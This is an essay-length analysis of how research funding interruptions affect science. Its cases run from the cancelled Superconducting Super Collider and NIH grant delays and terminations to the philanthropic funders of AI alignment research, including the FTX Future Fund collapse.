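The physicists and the government also fought over who was in charge. James Watkins, a retired admiral who became energy secretary in 1989, did not trust academics to manage large projects. He installed Edward Siskin, an engineer from the power plant industry, despite the contractor's objections. Many of the engineers came from defense companies and were used to other methods. Raddick names no single culprit in a report on a later discussion among people involved, but Thomas Kirk, who had led work on one of the detectors, recalled that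 the three leaders in Texas rarely spoke to one another. Riordan thinks that Siskin and a new project manager, the Stanford physicist John Rees, had the work under better control from 1992. By then the project had a bad reputation, which an eight-hour House hearing in June 1993 made worse despite finding no clear evidence of fraud.

### Waiting for Japan

The 1991 budget included an expected $1.7 billion from other countries. By the end of fiscal 1992, foreign contributions and pledges came to about $15 million, mainly labor and materials from India, Russia and China, according to GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992). In January 1993 the Department of Energy told Congress that it was confident of receiving only about $400 million by 1999.

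The Reagan administration had presented the collider as a way to restore American leadership in physics, which gave other countries little reason to pay for it. The administration had also fixed the design and the site before seeking partners. New York had proposed a ring that would cross into Canada and use cheap Canadian electricity, but the department ruled it out as unfair to the other states. European governments were also saving for their own machine.

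That left Japan as the only likely source of a large sum. President George H. W. Bush visited Tokyo in early 1992 but did not make the request that Japanese officials expected. A year later, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary circulated a draft letter in which President Clinton would ask for $1 billion. Riordan found memos showing that the National Security Council objected strongly, because the letter might suggest that the collider mattered more than Japanese aid to Russia. Clinton never sent the letter. Japanese officials hesitated largely because they were unsure that Congress would keep supporting the project, while its opponents in Congress kept citing the lack of foreign money.

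### Five years of votes

The collider had strong support at first. In 1989 the House defeated an attempt to cut its funds by 330 votes to 93, according to *101st Congress > House > Vote 108* in Voteview's database of roll calls. A 1991 attempt to cancel it also failed, according to APS's *October 1993*, but by a much smaller margin.

| Date | Chamber | For the collider | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
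| June 1989 | House | 330 | 93 |
| 1991 | House | 251 | 165 |
| June 1992 | House | 181 | 232 |
| August 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 |
| June 1993 | House | 150 | 280 |
| September 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 |
| October 1993 | House | 143 | 282 |

In 1992 the Senate rescued the project when its negotiators kept the collider in the final spending bill. The House passed the bill in September with $517 million for the collider, less than the $650 million that Bush had requested. The November election brought in many new members who had campaigned on cutting spending. In the key House vote of 1993, 81 of the 113 new members who voted opposed the collider, according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993).

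Returning members opposed the collider by 201 to 111 in October, so it would have lost even without the new members' votes. Many representatives who had tolerated the project in 1991 had evidently turned against it.

The collider's supporters again relied on the Senate to save it in 1993, but this time the strategy failed. After the Senate voted for full funding in September, House leaders kept the collider's opponents off the committee that would reconcile the two bills, and the committee restored the whole $640 million. On October 19 the House voted 264 to 159 against a motion that would have avoided a direct vote, then 282 to 143 to send the bill back with instructions to end the project. Two days later the negotiators agreed to end it, and AIP's *It's Over* (1993) reported that the $640 million would pay for closing the collider down.

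### Did the money already spent protect it?

GAO's April 1992 testimony, *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider*, reported that Congress had provided about $1.3 billion so far. GAO thought that continued funding would become more likely as the investment grew and construction advanced, even if costs rose and other countries did not help. It therefore advised Congress to fix the project's problems and secure foreign commitments early.

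The House voted to cancel the project two months later. By the time Congress did so, the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas another $409 million. AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993) quotes a House Democratic leader saying, before the cancellation, that the new members felt no commitment to finish, "no matter whether you pumped $2 billion into that tunnel or not".

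Past spending is a good reason to keep funding a project only if it has reduced the cost of finishing it. The collider's remaining cost rose from about $7 billion of the official $8.25 billion in April 1992 to at least $9 billion in October 1993. Part of the increase came from counting items that the earlier figure had omitted, but the cost to finish had risen even without them. A legislator who considered only future costs would have found the collider a worse value after another year and a half of construction.

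The bad reason is that politicians dislike admitting that they wasted money. That pressure was weak too, because more than a quarter of the House had arrived in January 1993 and had never voted for the collider. GAO may still be right about most projects, since one cancellation cannot disprove a claim about what is likely. But past spending does little to protect a project when the cost estimate rises faster than the work advances, or when the people who approved the spending have left.

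### Two expensive projects that survived

Writers on the collider have blamed its cancellation on rising costs, bad management, the end of the Cold War, the federal deficit and the concentration of its benefits in Texas. All of these were real, but two other projects survived some of the same problems, which helps to show how much each problem mattered.

The first is the American space station, which was more expensive than the collider and had many of the same troubles. In June 1993, in the same week that the House voted against the collider, the station survived by a single vote. That vote was on an authorization, however, and the following week the House kept the station's actual funding by 220 to 196. AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) also gives the 1992 results, so it is possible to compare how the two projects' margins changed:

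| Project | House margin, 1992 | House margin, June 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Space station | won by 56 | won by 1, then by 24 |
| Super Collider | lost by 51 | lost by 130 |

Both the collider and the space station lost support after the election, as one would expect if concern about the deficit hurt all large science projects. But the station had started more than 100 votes ahead. The deficit explains why the House wanted to cut something in 1993, but not why it chose the collider. The $640 million for the collider that year was only about 0.2 percent of a $300 billion deficit.

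The end of the Cold War also does not by itself explain why the collider was cancelled while the space station survived, since the station had been a Cold War project too. *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Riordan, 2000) gives the end of the Cold War special attention, and physicists surely lost influence when the rivalry with the Soviet Union disappeared. But the station's main advantage was that it provided more jobs, spread more widely. The collider's laboratory boasted of orders worth nearly $800 million in 46 states, but most were small. A spokesman for the collider complained that the project was large enough to attract attention but did not provide enough jobs to save it.

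The choice of a Texas site also cannot fully explain the cancellation, because the House gave the collider its largest majority seven months after the department chose the site. Narrow support became dangerous later, when members had to find cuts and Texas had lost its most powerful allies in Washington: House Speaker Jim Wright, Senate finance committee chairman Lloyd Bentsen and President Bush.

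The Large Hadron Collider is a better test of whether cost growth is enough to end a project. It was completed even though its estimated cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb put the eventual overruns at more than 40 percent. Kirk pointed out that other physics projects had also been completed even though their costs doubled during design. Cost growth made the Super Collider easier to attack, but it is not enough to end a project that its funders want to keep.

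CERN is a treaty organization. Its member governments contribute according to the size of their economies, and a council of their representatives runs it, generally by consensus. The council dealt with a large cost overrun on the Large Hadron Collider in 2001. The project never faced a yearly vote on whether to cancel it, and no parliament could summon its manager to testify under oath. Cas Milner, a physicist who worked on the Super Collider, has long wanted the United States to join a similar organization before it builds another large laboratory. In *Issues that pushed the SSC's demise* (2017), he argues that a treaty would lower the risk of Congress cancelling a project in one of some twenty annual votes.

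The comparison supports him only in part, because the LHC had several other advantages. It reused a tunnel and smaller accelerators that CERN already owned. Lyndon Evans, a physicist with decades of experience on proton colliders, managed it throughout, with a team that had worked together for years. CERN's council approved construction only in 1996, after countries outside CERN had promised money and equipment. Even a signed agreement can leave funding to a yearly decision by Congress, which withheld most of the American payment to ITER in fiscal 2008. CERN's members pay into a common budget, which is a stronger arrangement than a promise to ask Congress for money each year.

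Bad management is the hardest cause to assess. The LHC was well run and survived, but the space station also survived despite many problems. The most damaging findings about the Super Collider came after the House had first voted to cancel it. Poor management most likely widened the margin of defeat in 1993 and made a compromise harder, but support for the project was already weak.

### Was Congress right to cancel it?

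Some of the strongest opposition came from other physicists. Philip Anderson of Princeton, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the physics of solids, thought the results of particle physics almost irrelevant to the rest of science and to ordinary life. James Krumhansl, president of the American Physical Society in 1989, told Representative Sherwood Boehlert that the collider's value was "highly overrated", and Boehlert became one of its leading opponents. Boehlert argued in the House that federal science agencies were turning down more than two thirds of grant applications while one project in one subfield would cost $11 billion. AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993) reprints his speech. Beyond the cost of construction, GAO expected the finished machine to cost $380 million a year to run.

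Defenders replied that the comparison was misleading. Representative Robert Livingston pointed out that Congress gave the National Institutes of Health $10 billion to $11 billion every year, so the collider was hardly depriving other research of money. Glashow and Lederman had answered the charge of irrelevance in 1985 with a story about a visitor from another planet who watches a game of chess. They wrote that most scientists already know the rules of nature that concern them and are learning to play well, while particle physicists are still trying to find out the rules, though they conceded that both tasks were important. Their argument is a reason to support particle physics, but it doesn't justify spending $11 billion on it.

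According to the American Physical Society's history, cancelling the collider did not lead to more money for other areas of physics. This weakens the critics' claim that small science would gain from cancellation, but it does not show that small science would have been safe from cuts if construction had continued. The collider's yearly budget would have had to grow considerably in the late 1990s, and some of that money might have come from other research.

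In 1993 legislators had to decide whether the results were worth at least another $9 billion. They could reasonably have said no, especially with a cheaper European machine on the way. The LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012 at about half its design energy, so the Super Collider's planned 40 TeV was far more than that discovery required. But nobody knew this in 1993, and the Super Collider could also have searched for much heavier particles. No machine has since reached its planned energy, so the scientific loss may have been large or close to nothing.

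The stronger criticism concerns the decisions of the 1980s. Riordan believes that a 20 TeV collider, or an extension of Fermilab for about $1 billion, would probably have survived and found the Higgs years earlier. He and his co-authors estimate that building in Texas rather than at Fermilab added about $2 billion. The argument is persuasive on cost, but it slightly overstates the case for the smaller machines. Riordan himself notes that the Dedicated Collider, as first designed, probably would not have produced enough collisions to find the Higgs. Small size also had not saved Isabelle, which the physicists gave up to get a bigger machine.

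### Staff, tunnel and American particle physics

The laboratory had about 2,000 employees when Congress ended the project. Nearly all received termination notices between Thanksgiving and Christmas, with up to 90 days' pay. John Peoples, the director of Fermilab, took charge of the closure and planned to hire 18 of the laboratory's 150 particle physicists. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013) cites a 1994 survey in which about half of the collider's scientists had left physics, some for jobs in finance. Many employees also lost money on their houses because so many were selling at once.

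A committee of the National Research Council advised Texas to keep perhaps 100 of the best scientists and engineers while it looked for a new use for the site. The committee estimated that this would cost $20 million to $30 million a year and warned that the chance would pass within months, since the equipment would be worth little without people who understood it. No new laboratory followed. The government sold the equipment, and workers filled in the access shafts. Rainwater collects in what is left of the tunnel. An investor bought the site for a data center in 2006 but died a few months later, and a chemical manufacturer took it over in 2012.

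After the Tevatron, American particle physicists had no large machine of their own. The buying power of the Department of Energy's operating and equipment budgets for the field had already fallen by about 20 percent between fiscal 1990 and 1995, according to AIP's *Funding Scenarios* (1994). The panel that reported these figures recommended joining the LHC, and according to *How hadron collider experiments contributed to the development of QCD* (2018), the department later planned to spend more than $531 million on it. Americans therefore took part in the discovery of the Higgs at a small fraction of what their own collider would have cost. Accelerator designers did less well. Their division of the American Physical Society lost 361 members between 1993 and 2013, and its share of the society's membership fell from 3.4 to 2.3 percent.

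## How often programs are stopped and what an interruption costs

Famous cancellations are a biased sample. The Super Collider is well known because it cost about $2 billion and left a tunnel under Texas, but few outsiders hear of a project that an agency drops after two years of design work. Famous cases therefore make a typical cancellation look more expensive than it is. Estimating how often projects are cancelled requires a full list of them, including the ones that succeeded.

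### Eighty projects at the Department of Energy

GAO's *Opportunity to Improve Management of Major System Acquisitions* (1996) contains such a list for one agency. It covers projects that the Department of Energy considered critical to its mission and expected to cost more than $250 million, a threshold that it lowered to $100 million in 1990. The department ran 80 of them between 1980 and 1996. GAO gives the totals below, and sorting its lists by project gives the split:

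| | Completed | Ended early | Still running in 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion and basic-science facilities | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| All other projects | 9 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 15 | 31 | 34 |

Of the 46 projects that had ended, 67 percent ended early. That figure overstates the risk, because an agency can cancel a project in any year but needs many years to complete one. Even if the department completed every project still running, 39 percent of all the projects would have ended early.

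The science facilities did better than the rest. The department cancelled 6 of the 16, and all four that were unfinished in 1996 later opened. The other six were already complete by then, but they include MFTF-B, the fusion machine that never ran an experiment.

A yearly rate is harder to work out because GAO does not give the number of projects running each year. If about 34 projects were always running, as in 1996, 31 cancellations in roughly sixteen and a half years would be 5 to 6 percent a year. This is close to the 5 percent in the invented example at the start, in which almost two thirds of twenty-year programs end early.

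The cancellations came in two waves. Thirteen projects ended between 1981 and 1985 and fifteen between 1990 and 1996, but only one ended from 1986 to 1989. (GAO has no date for the other two.) Both waves followed a change in what the government wanted. Four projects to make fuel from coal ended in July 1981, six months after Reagan took office, and a fifth ended in 1984. The department had spent $459 million on the five, but the new administration did not think demonstration projects were the department's job. The second wave came as the Cold War ended and included several plants for nuclear weapons materials.

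GAO's figures for the cancelled projects add up to about $10.5 billion. Four projects account for three quarters of that: a uranium enrichment plant, the Super Collider, a breeder reactor (one designed to make more fuel than it uses) and a reactor for weapons materials. The median cancelled project had cost about $76 million, roughly a thirtieth as much as the collider.

Cancelling one project can also make another useless. In August 1984 the department completed a $234 million building in Washington State for making and examining breeder reactor fuel. Congress had already cut off the breeder program, and the building became offices and storage.

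GAO blamed the cancellations and delays on changing missions, year-by-year funding, poor incentives and a shortage of skilled staff, a judgment its auditors did not test statistically. Year-by-year funding was also normal for the projects the department completed, so it cannot by itself explain which ones were cancelled. Its effect on cost is easier to see in the Main Injector, an accelerator at Fermilab that received only 40 percent of its planned money in its first three years. By 1996 the accelerator's estimated cost had risen from $197 million to $259 million, and its completion date had slipped by almost three years.

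The list has other limits. The department had not kept full records, so GAO reconstructed the figures from budget documents and officials' accounts, and it did not verify them. The list also covers only large projects at one department with an unusually unsettled mission. It leaves out grant-funded university laboratories, foundation-funded groups and company research teams. Most AI alignment research happens in such groups, whose main expense is people or computing time. Economists have studied interruptions to grants in much more detail.

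### A doubled health budget and the freeze that followed

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Congress raised its budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003 and then nearly stopped increasing it. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) uses budget and grant records to show that NIH spending, adjusted for general inflation, rose by 76 percent during the doubling and fell by 6.6 percent between 2004 and 2007. Adjusted for the prices of biomedical research instead, it rose by 66 percent and then fell by 10.9 percent.

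This was a small fall after a very large rise, but it was hard on applicants:

| Standard NIH research grants | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for new grants | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| New grants awarded | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate, new grants | 24 percent | 16 percent |
| Success rate, renewals | 49 percent | 35 percent |

Researchers who feared losing their funding submitted more proposals, which lowered the success rate further and increased the work of writing and reviewing them. NIH also cut the number of lead scientists in its own laboratories by 9 percent.

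Freeman and Van Reenen explain the damage with a model that economists use for investment in machinery. The number of scientists this year, *K*ₜ, equals this year's recruits, *I*ₜ, plus last year's scientists who stayed:

*K*ₜ = *I*ₜ + (1 − *δ*)*K*ₜ₋₁

Here *δ* is the share who leave each year. Suppose that a field has 1,000 scientists, that 5 percent leave every year, and that a funder wants 1,250. The funder can add the extra 250 quickly or slowly:

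| | Over five years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists added each year, after replacing leavers | 50 | 25 |
| Recruits in the last year of growth | 110 | 86 |
| Recruits in the following year | 63 | 63 |
| Fall in recruiting | 43 percent | 28 percent |

Recruiting collapses when growth stops, even without a budget cut, and the people who trained during the boom then compete for far fewer openings. Faster growth also disrupts laboratories more. If each year's disruption is proportional to the square of the number of people added that year, the five-year plan causes twice as much total disruption as the ten-year plan.

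The evidence on scientific output is weak because the doubling was a single event with no comparison group. American biomedical publications rose steadily after 1999, with no obvious jump. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the extra money, or whether the papers got better. Their case for slower budget growth rests mainly on the model and on what happened to young researchers. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, they suggest adding a little money to every grant, which universities would save and spend when budgets stop growing.

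### What a late grant does to a laboratory

The standard NIH grant, the R01, usually lasts four or five years, and the head of the laboratory can then apply to renew it. Sometimes NIH approves the renewal but the money arrives late. *Science, interrupted* (Tham 2023) used these delays to measure the effect of a temporary funding gap. All the grants in the study were eventually renewed, so the interrupted projects were not simply the ones that deserved to end.

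About a fifth of the renewals arrived more than 30 days late. Tham compared spending in the affected laboratories with spending over the same months in laboratories whose money arrived on time. Among laboratories with a single R01, 72 had a gap and 284 did not. The interrupted laboratories spent 52 percent less over sixteen months, and 96 percent less in the worst month. They caught up about nine months after the old grant expired. In the month after expiry, they paid about 87 percent fewer people from their NIH grants. A year later, their postdoctoral researchers were still 13 percentage points less likely to be on any grant's payroll.

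Some of these people may have kept their jobs, because universities can pay staff from their own funds, which the data do not cover. NIH may also have paid first for the projects it liked best. This probably had little effect on the spending results, since even a good laboratory has to stop spending when it runs out of money. Tham found no clear effect on publications, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

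The share of grant renewals that came late also depended on how each part of NIH handled uncertainty. Two government shutdowns disrupted grantmaking in fiscal 1996. At the National Cancer Institute, more than 40 percent of that year's renewals came late, compared with just over 10 percent at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. An agency can therefore limit the harm when Congress passes a budget late.

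*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used tax and census records to follow about 4,200 people from 600 laboratories with a single R01 grant. After a funding gap of more than 30 days, the share with no job in the United States rose by three percentage points, an increase of almost 40 percent. Among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, it rose by 6.1 points. The effect lasted for at least five years. About half of those pushed out of American employment seem to have left the country, and nearly nine in ten published less. People who kept working in the United States earned 20 percent less than their counterparts in laboratories without a gap.

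Most people in interrupted laboratories stayed, so the gaps caused a slow loss of staff. Even short gaps had this effect, and gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm, probably because staff have to decide whether to look for other work before anyone knows how long the wait will be. One laboratory head told the researchers about a technician who had already started another job when the money arrived. The study leaves out grants that NIH never renewed, so it cannot measure the harm from a permanent cancellation, which is probably greater.

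Laboratories with more than one R01 kept their spending stable when one grant was late, and Tham and colleagues found no effect on the jobs or pay of the about 13,500 people who worked in them. These laboratories were about twice as large as those with only one R01 and may have had other advantages, so the second grant may not fully explain the difference. But lab heads said in interviews that having more than one grant helped because they could move salaries between them.

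In these studies the second grant normally came from NIH too. It protected the laboratory because the two grants expired at different times, but it would have helped little if NIH had stopped paying both. Having several grants from one funder protects a group against a late payment, but the group needs a separate funder to be protected if the first decides to stop funding it.

### When a whole field loses money

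In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues studied funding cuts that affected everyone in a narrow field, whereas a delayed renewal affects only one laboratory. They found 61 federal research programs, such as one for cardiovascular disease, whose funding fell by at least 40 percent in a single year and later recovered. Using records from 2001 to 2017, they compared about 1,300 people at 22 universities who had depended on those programs with about 16,700 whose programs had no such cut.

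Funding for the affected programs returned to its previous level in less than three years, but the effect on individual researchers' funding lasted longer. The affected researchers published about 15 percent less, and the missing papers tended to be more basic and more cited. Their chance of founding or joining a new technology company fell by about 80 percent, while their chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled. Both events are rare, at about 2 in every 1,000 people a year, so these large percentage changes involve few people.

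Private funding helps explain the rise in patents. In fields where companies already paid for some research, it rose by 29 percent as federal money fell. Companies usually want rights to the results, and the extra patents were more often owned by private firms and tended to be of lower quality. Companies kept some researchers at work, but on terms that changed what they produced. This matters for the common argument that cuts are justified because companies are spending more. In 2004 the government reduced DARPA's funding of university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly on those grounds.

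All the effects came from researchers who had not won a grant recently and so needed new money just when it was short. The study's main weakness is its assumption that the cuts were unrelated to the fields' scientific prospects. The quick recoveries and the lack of any earlier decline make this assumption plausible. The publication results also cover only biomedical journals, and the method cannot measure what happens when a field's money never comes back.

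### Why losing a grant sometimes matters little

Some research suggests that grants make little difference. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be nearly alike, so the comparison comes close to an experiment. Freeman and Van Reenen report that the winners published only slightly more, although the difference was larger for younger scientists.

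The result from the former Soviet Union is very different. Public money for science there largely disappeared after 1991, and the financier George Soros paid for emergency grants to more than 28,000 scientists. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) also compared people on either side of a cutoff, here the one for grant eligibility, using a database that recorded scientists' publications and where they worked. The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff, made them more likely to stay in science, and had lasting effects. The main limitation is that the estimate applies to scientists near the cutoff, and the strongest and weakest may have responded differently.

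These findings fit together once one asks what other money each scientist could get:

| What happened | Other money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NIH narrowly rejected one application | Other grants, or a second try | Slightly fewer publications |
| One of a laboratory's several grants came late | The remaining grants | Stable spending |
| Federal money for a field fell sharply | Some, mostly from companies | Total funding down 14 percent, publications down 15 percent |
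| A laboratory's only large grant came late | Very little | Spending down 52 percent over sixteen months |
| A country's science funding disappeared | Almost none | A grant more than doubled publications |

The size of a funding loss matters less than how much of it a researcher can replace, and how soon. The scientists Jacob and Lefgren studied had good prospects of replacing theirs because the rest of the funding system was unchanged, and the money one of them missed went to another scientist in the same field. When a major funder leaves a field, all the researchers it supported look for new funding at once, and the other funders cannot support them all. The small effect of one rejected application is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of a funder's departure.

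Jacob and Lefgren may have found a small effect partly because publications are a slow and rough measure, and not only because of replacement money. Tham could not detect a change in publications even in laboratories whose spending had almost stopped.

### The American grant terminations of 2025

In 2025 the second Trump administration began ending large numbers of research grants mid-term. *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence* (Deng, 2026) reports an estimate by Grant Witness, a group that tracks the terminations, that the government had ended, frozen or disrupted nearly 5,800 NIH grants since March 2025. One of the group's founders had lost a federal grant and later got it back. *Science under Threat* (2026) reports that the government had cancelled or suspended 1,996 National Science Foundation grants by January 2026.

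The White House said it would stop funding "politicized research" and pay for the best science instead. The health department, which oversees NIH, said it was moving money to the strongest research and to urgent health needs. Officials had also scrutinized grants and applications containing words on a list. Whatever the merits of these priorities, most of the cancellations were political, because the reasons for them concern the subject of the research much more than its progress.

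Universities, states and researchers sued. In June 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled many of the NIH terminations illegal. In August the Supreme Court voted five to four to pause the part of his order that restored the grants, because it thought claims for the money probably belonged in a different court. Even so, court orders and settlements had helped to restore about 4,550 of the NIH grants by August 2026, 78 percent of the total that Grant Witness counted.

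NIH awarded $27.17 billion in the year to September 2025, more than in the year before, even though thousands of projects lost their funding. A stable overall budget therefore doesn't prove that individual programs are safe.

New awards were late in 2026 as well. In April, Powers Health's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026) reported that one NIH institute had warned it might leave as much as $500 million unspent because it had too few staff to process grants. The health department partly blamed an earlier government shutdown and said its timing was back to normal. By the end of July, NIH said it had made more awards than at the same point in 2025. The total had recovered within a few months, but the studies of late renewals suggest that delays of that length are enough to lose people.

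The early effects resemble those of the NIH freeze twenty years before. Researchers are again sending in more applications to improve their chances, and much of the harm is again falling on young people. Fifty-five leading research universities admitted 15 percent fewer doctoral students in the fall of 2026 than a year earlier, after a substantial drop the year before. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of this decline the terminations caused. When his funding slowed, Bradley Moore, an oceanographer in San Diego, let his team shrink from 18 people to 12 and hired one new postdoctoral researcher instead of the usual four, even though he still had several federal grants and some savings from royalties.

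Restoring a grant does not bring back the people who have left. The 2025 terminations may well prove worse than the late renewals because they came in the middle of grants, when nobody had planned for a gap, and affected many laboratories at once. Researchers will not be able to measure the same five-year effects until about 2030. More interruptions of this kind are possible under the White House budget office's proposed grant rule. *Comments to OMB Regarding Its Proposed Rule to Revise the Guidance* (2026), from the technology policy institute ITIF, calls the rule's termination powers a serious threat to American science.

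### People, equipment and know-how

Funding itself can recover within months after a late grant and within three years after the field-wide cuts that Babina and colleagues studied.

Equipment can usually be replaced too, since ordinary instruments are for sale, and an owner can store a machine or lend it out. A unique machine, such as a half-built accelerator, is harder to replace because a new one would need another decade of political support. The committee advising Texas on the Super Collider's equipment warned that even with such a machine, the loss is partly a loss of people.

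The best-documented lasting harm is the loss of people. Students and postdoctoral researchers are the most likely to leave, since they have temporary contracts and can most easily start again elsewhere. Faculty members mostly keep their jobs, so a department can look intact for years after it has lost the people who would have replaced them. Training successors is slow. In 2005, scientists receiving their first R01 grant were almost 43 years old on average.

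Know-how is probably even harder to recover, though no study here measures this directly. Some of it survives in papers and software. The rest is knowledge a group shares, such as which methods it has already tried without success, and much of that is lost when the members scatter, even if each finds a good job. A funder can hire back one expert, but to recover what the team knew together, it would have to persuade most of the members to return at the same time.

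This suggests that emergency money should go to salaries first, but universities tend to do the opposite. An administrator told Tham that it was easier to get internal funds for essential supplies, such as live animals, than for staff, and that a laboratory head in difficulty might be advised to run a smaller group.

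## Philanthropic funding of alignment research, 2000 to 2026

AI alignment research developed outside the public grant system, and for its first fifteen years a few wealthy people paid for most of it. By late 2026 the field had far more philanthropic money than ever, but it had also gone through several interruptions, some of them unrelated to a shortage of money.

### The first donors

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. The Atkinses provided the first money. The institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out to build advanced AI quickly but turned to studying its dangers within a few years. For most of its first decade it spent well under $1 million a year. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became a major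 donor in 2006, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, followed a few years later. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with help from a large gift to the university from the technology writer James Martin.

The first large sum for academic researchers came from Elon Musk, who gave $10 million in January 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had helped found. That July the institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects, mostly at universities. Its second round, in 2018, came to only about $2 million. Musk's gift drew new people into the subject but could not sustain the 37 projects without further funding.

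### Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn

Open Philanthropy contributed about $1.2 million to the 2015 round, its first grant in the field. The organization had grown out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from the online grantmaking platform Manifund. Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and in 2017 it promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

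A funder of that size could decide the fate of a research agenda, a line of work with its own central question and methods. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 while expressing strong reservations about its research. A year later it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because one machine learning researcher had reviewed one of MIRI's results very favorably.

Tallinn built up a second source of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which he has financed since 2019, asks a group of evaluators to rate applications and lets the funder decide how much weight each evaluator gets. The yearly totals up to 2022 come from adding up the rounds in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and the later ones from a chart that Manifund cites:

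| Year | SFF grants |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $33 million |
| 2024 | $41 million |
| 2025 | $35 million |
| 2026 | $64 million |

These totals cover all of the fund's causes. In 2025, about $29 million of its $34.33 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The fund has usually given away more than it forecast. In the first half of 2023, for example, it distributed $21 million after estimating $10 million. Applicants welcome the extra money, but they cannot hire ahead of time using funding they don't expect.

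### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other long-term causes. To move quickly, the fund gave more than a hundred people their own budgets from which to recommend grants, a practice called regranting. It had committed about $132 million by the end of June and about $160 million by September.

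FTX ran out of money in early November. The Future Fund's team resigned on November 10 and warned that the fund probably could not honor many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Grantees still waiting for their money lost it unless another funder replaced it. Those who had already received it risked having to return it. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate recover money that the company transferred in the two years before it filed, if the transfer was fraudulent or if the company was insolvent and got too little in return. The Future Fund was less than nine months old, so all its grants fell within that period, and a charity gives its donor almost nothing of financial value.

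The estate did pursue some of this money:

- Effective Ventures, the legal home of several charities in the effective altruism movement (which tries to direct giving to where it does the most good), agreed to pay back about $26.8 million. This equaled everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.
- The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million, and the estate went to court in 2023 for records of the payments.
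- Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, faced a claim for about $5 million.

The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, decided to return its $1.25 million grant of its own accord.

The possibility that the FTX estate will reclaim a grant shortens the time a group can keep operating, even if the estate never files a claim. Suppose a group spends $100,000 a month and has $1.2 million in the bank, half of it from FTX. It has enough money for a year. If its directors set the FTX money aside in case they have to return it, the group has enough for six months and may have to stop hiring immediately.

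Other funders replaced part of the money. Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees, and SFF offered fast grants between its main rounds. But Open Philanthropy also paused most new commitments in its long-term programs, because it now had to choose among many more good projects. Moskovitz's fortune had shrunk too, since the share price of Facebook's parent company fell by almost two thirds in 2022. SFF's larger rounds in 2023 probably helped, though they came months after the collapse. The Future Fund had announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy later ran a similar but smaller contest with a total of $225,000.

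The collapse of the Future Fund is the field's clearest case of funding volatility. More careful grantmaking would not have saved the fund, but grantees might have been safer if they had received their money early and had other donors.

### Good Ventures leaves some areas

The next interruption came in mid-2024, when Good Ventures, which still had plenty of money, announced that it would stop funding several smaller areas of Open Philanthropy's work. These included research on the possible moral status of digital minds, work on the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and support for some groups connected with the rationalist community, the network around LessWrong that produced much early alignment research.

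Moskovitz explained that money had come to feel almost unlimited, and that he and his colleagues had wrongly treated their other resources for giving as unlimited too. An unusual grant takes time to defend and can damage a funder's reputation in its other work. He wanted to spend more of that effort on AI safety, so Good Ventures left these areas partly to protect its main work in that field.

Critics thought this shortsighted. They argued that early, rather strange research on subjects such as decision theory and the far future had attracted several of the field's other large donors, and that fewer such donors might arrive if nobody funded it. The argument is plausible for the donors of the 2010s, but weaker now that AI itself attracts attention and much of the new money comes from people who work in the industry.

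A more practical complaint came from a reader replying to *lukeprog's quick takes*, a discussion thread started by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The reader had no objection if Good Ventures preferred not to fund right-of-center policy work in the United States, but argued that when a whole field depends so heavily on one funder, the funder should say openly which areas it will not fund. People who care about those areas could then change their plans, for instance by earning money to donate. When an exclusion is unannounced, applicants lose months, and other donors may wrongly assume that the large funder has the subject covered.

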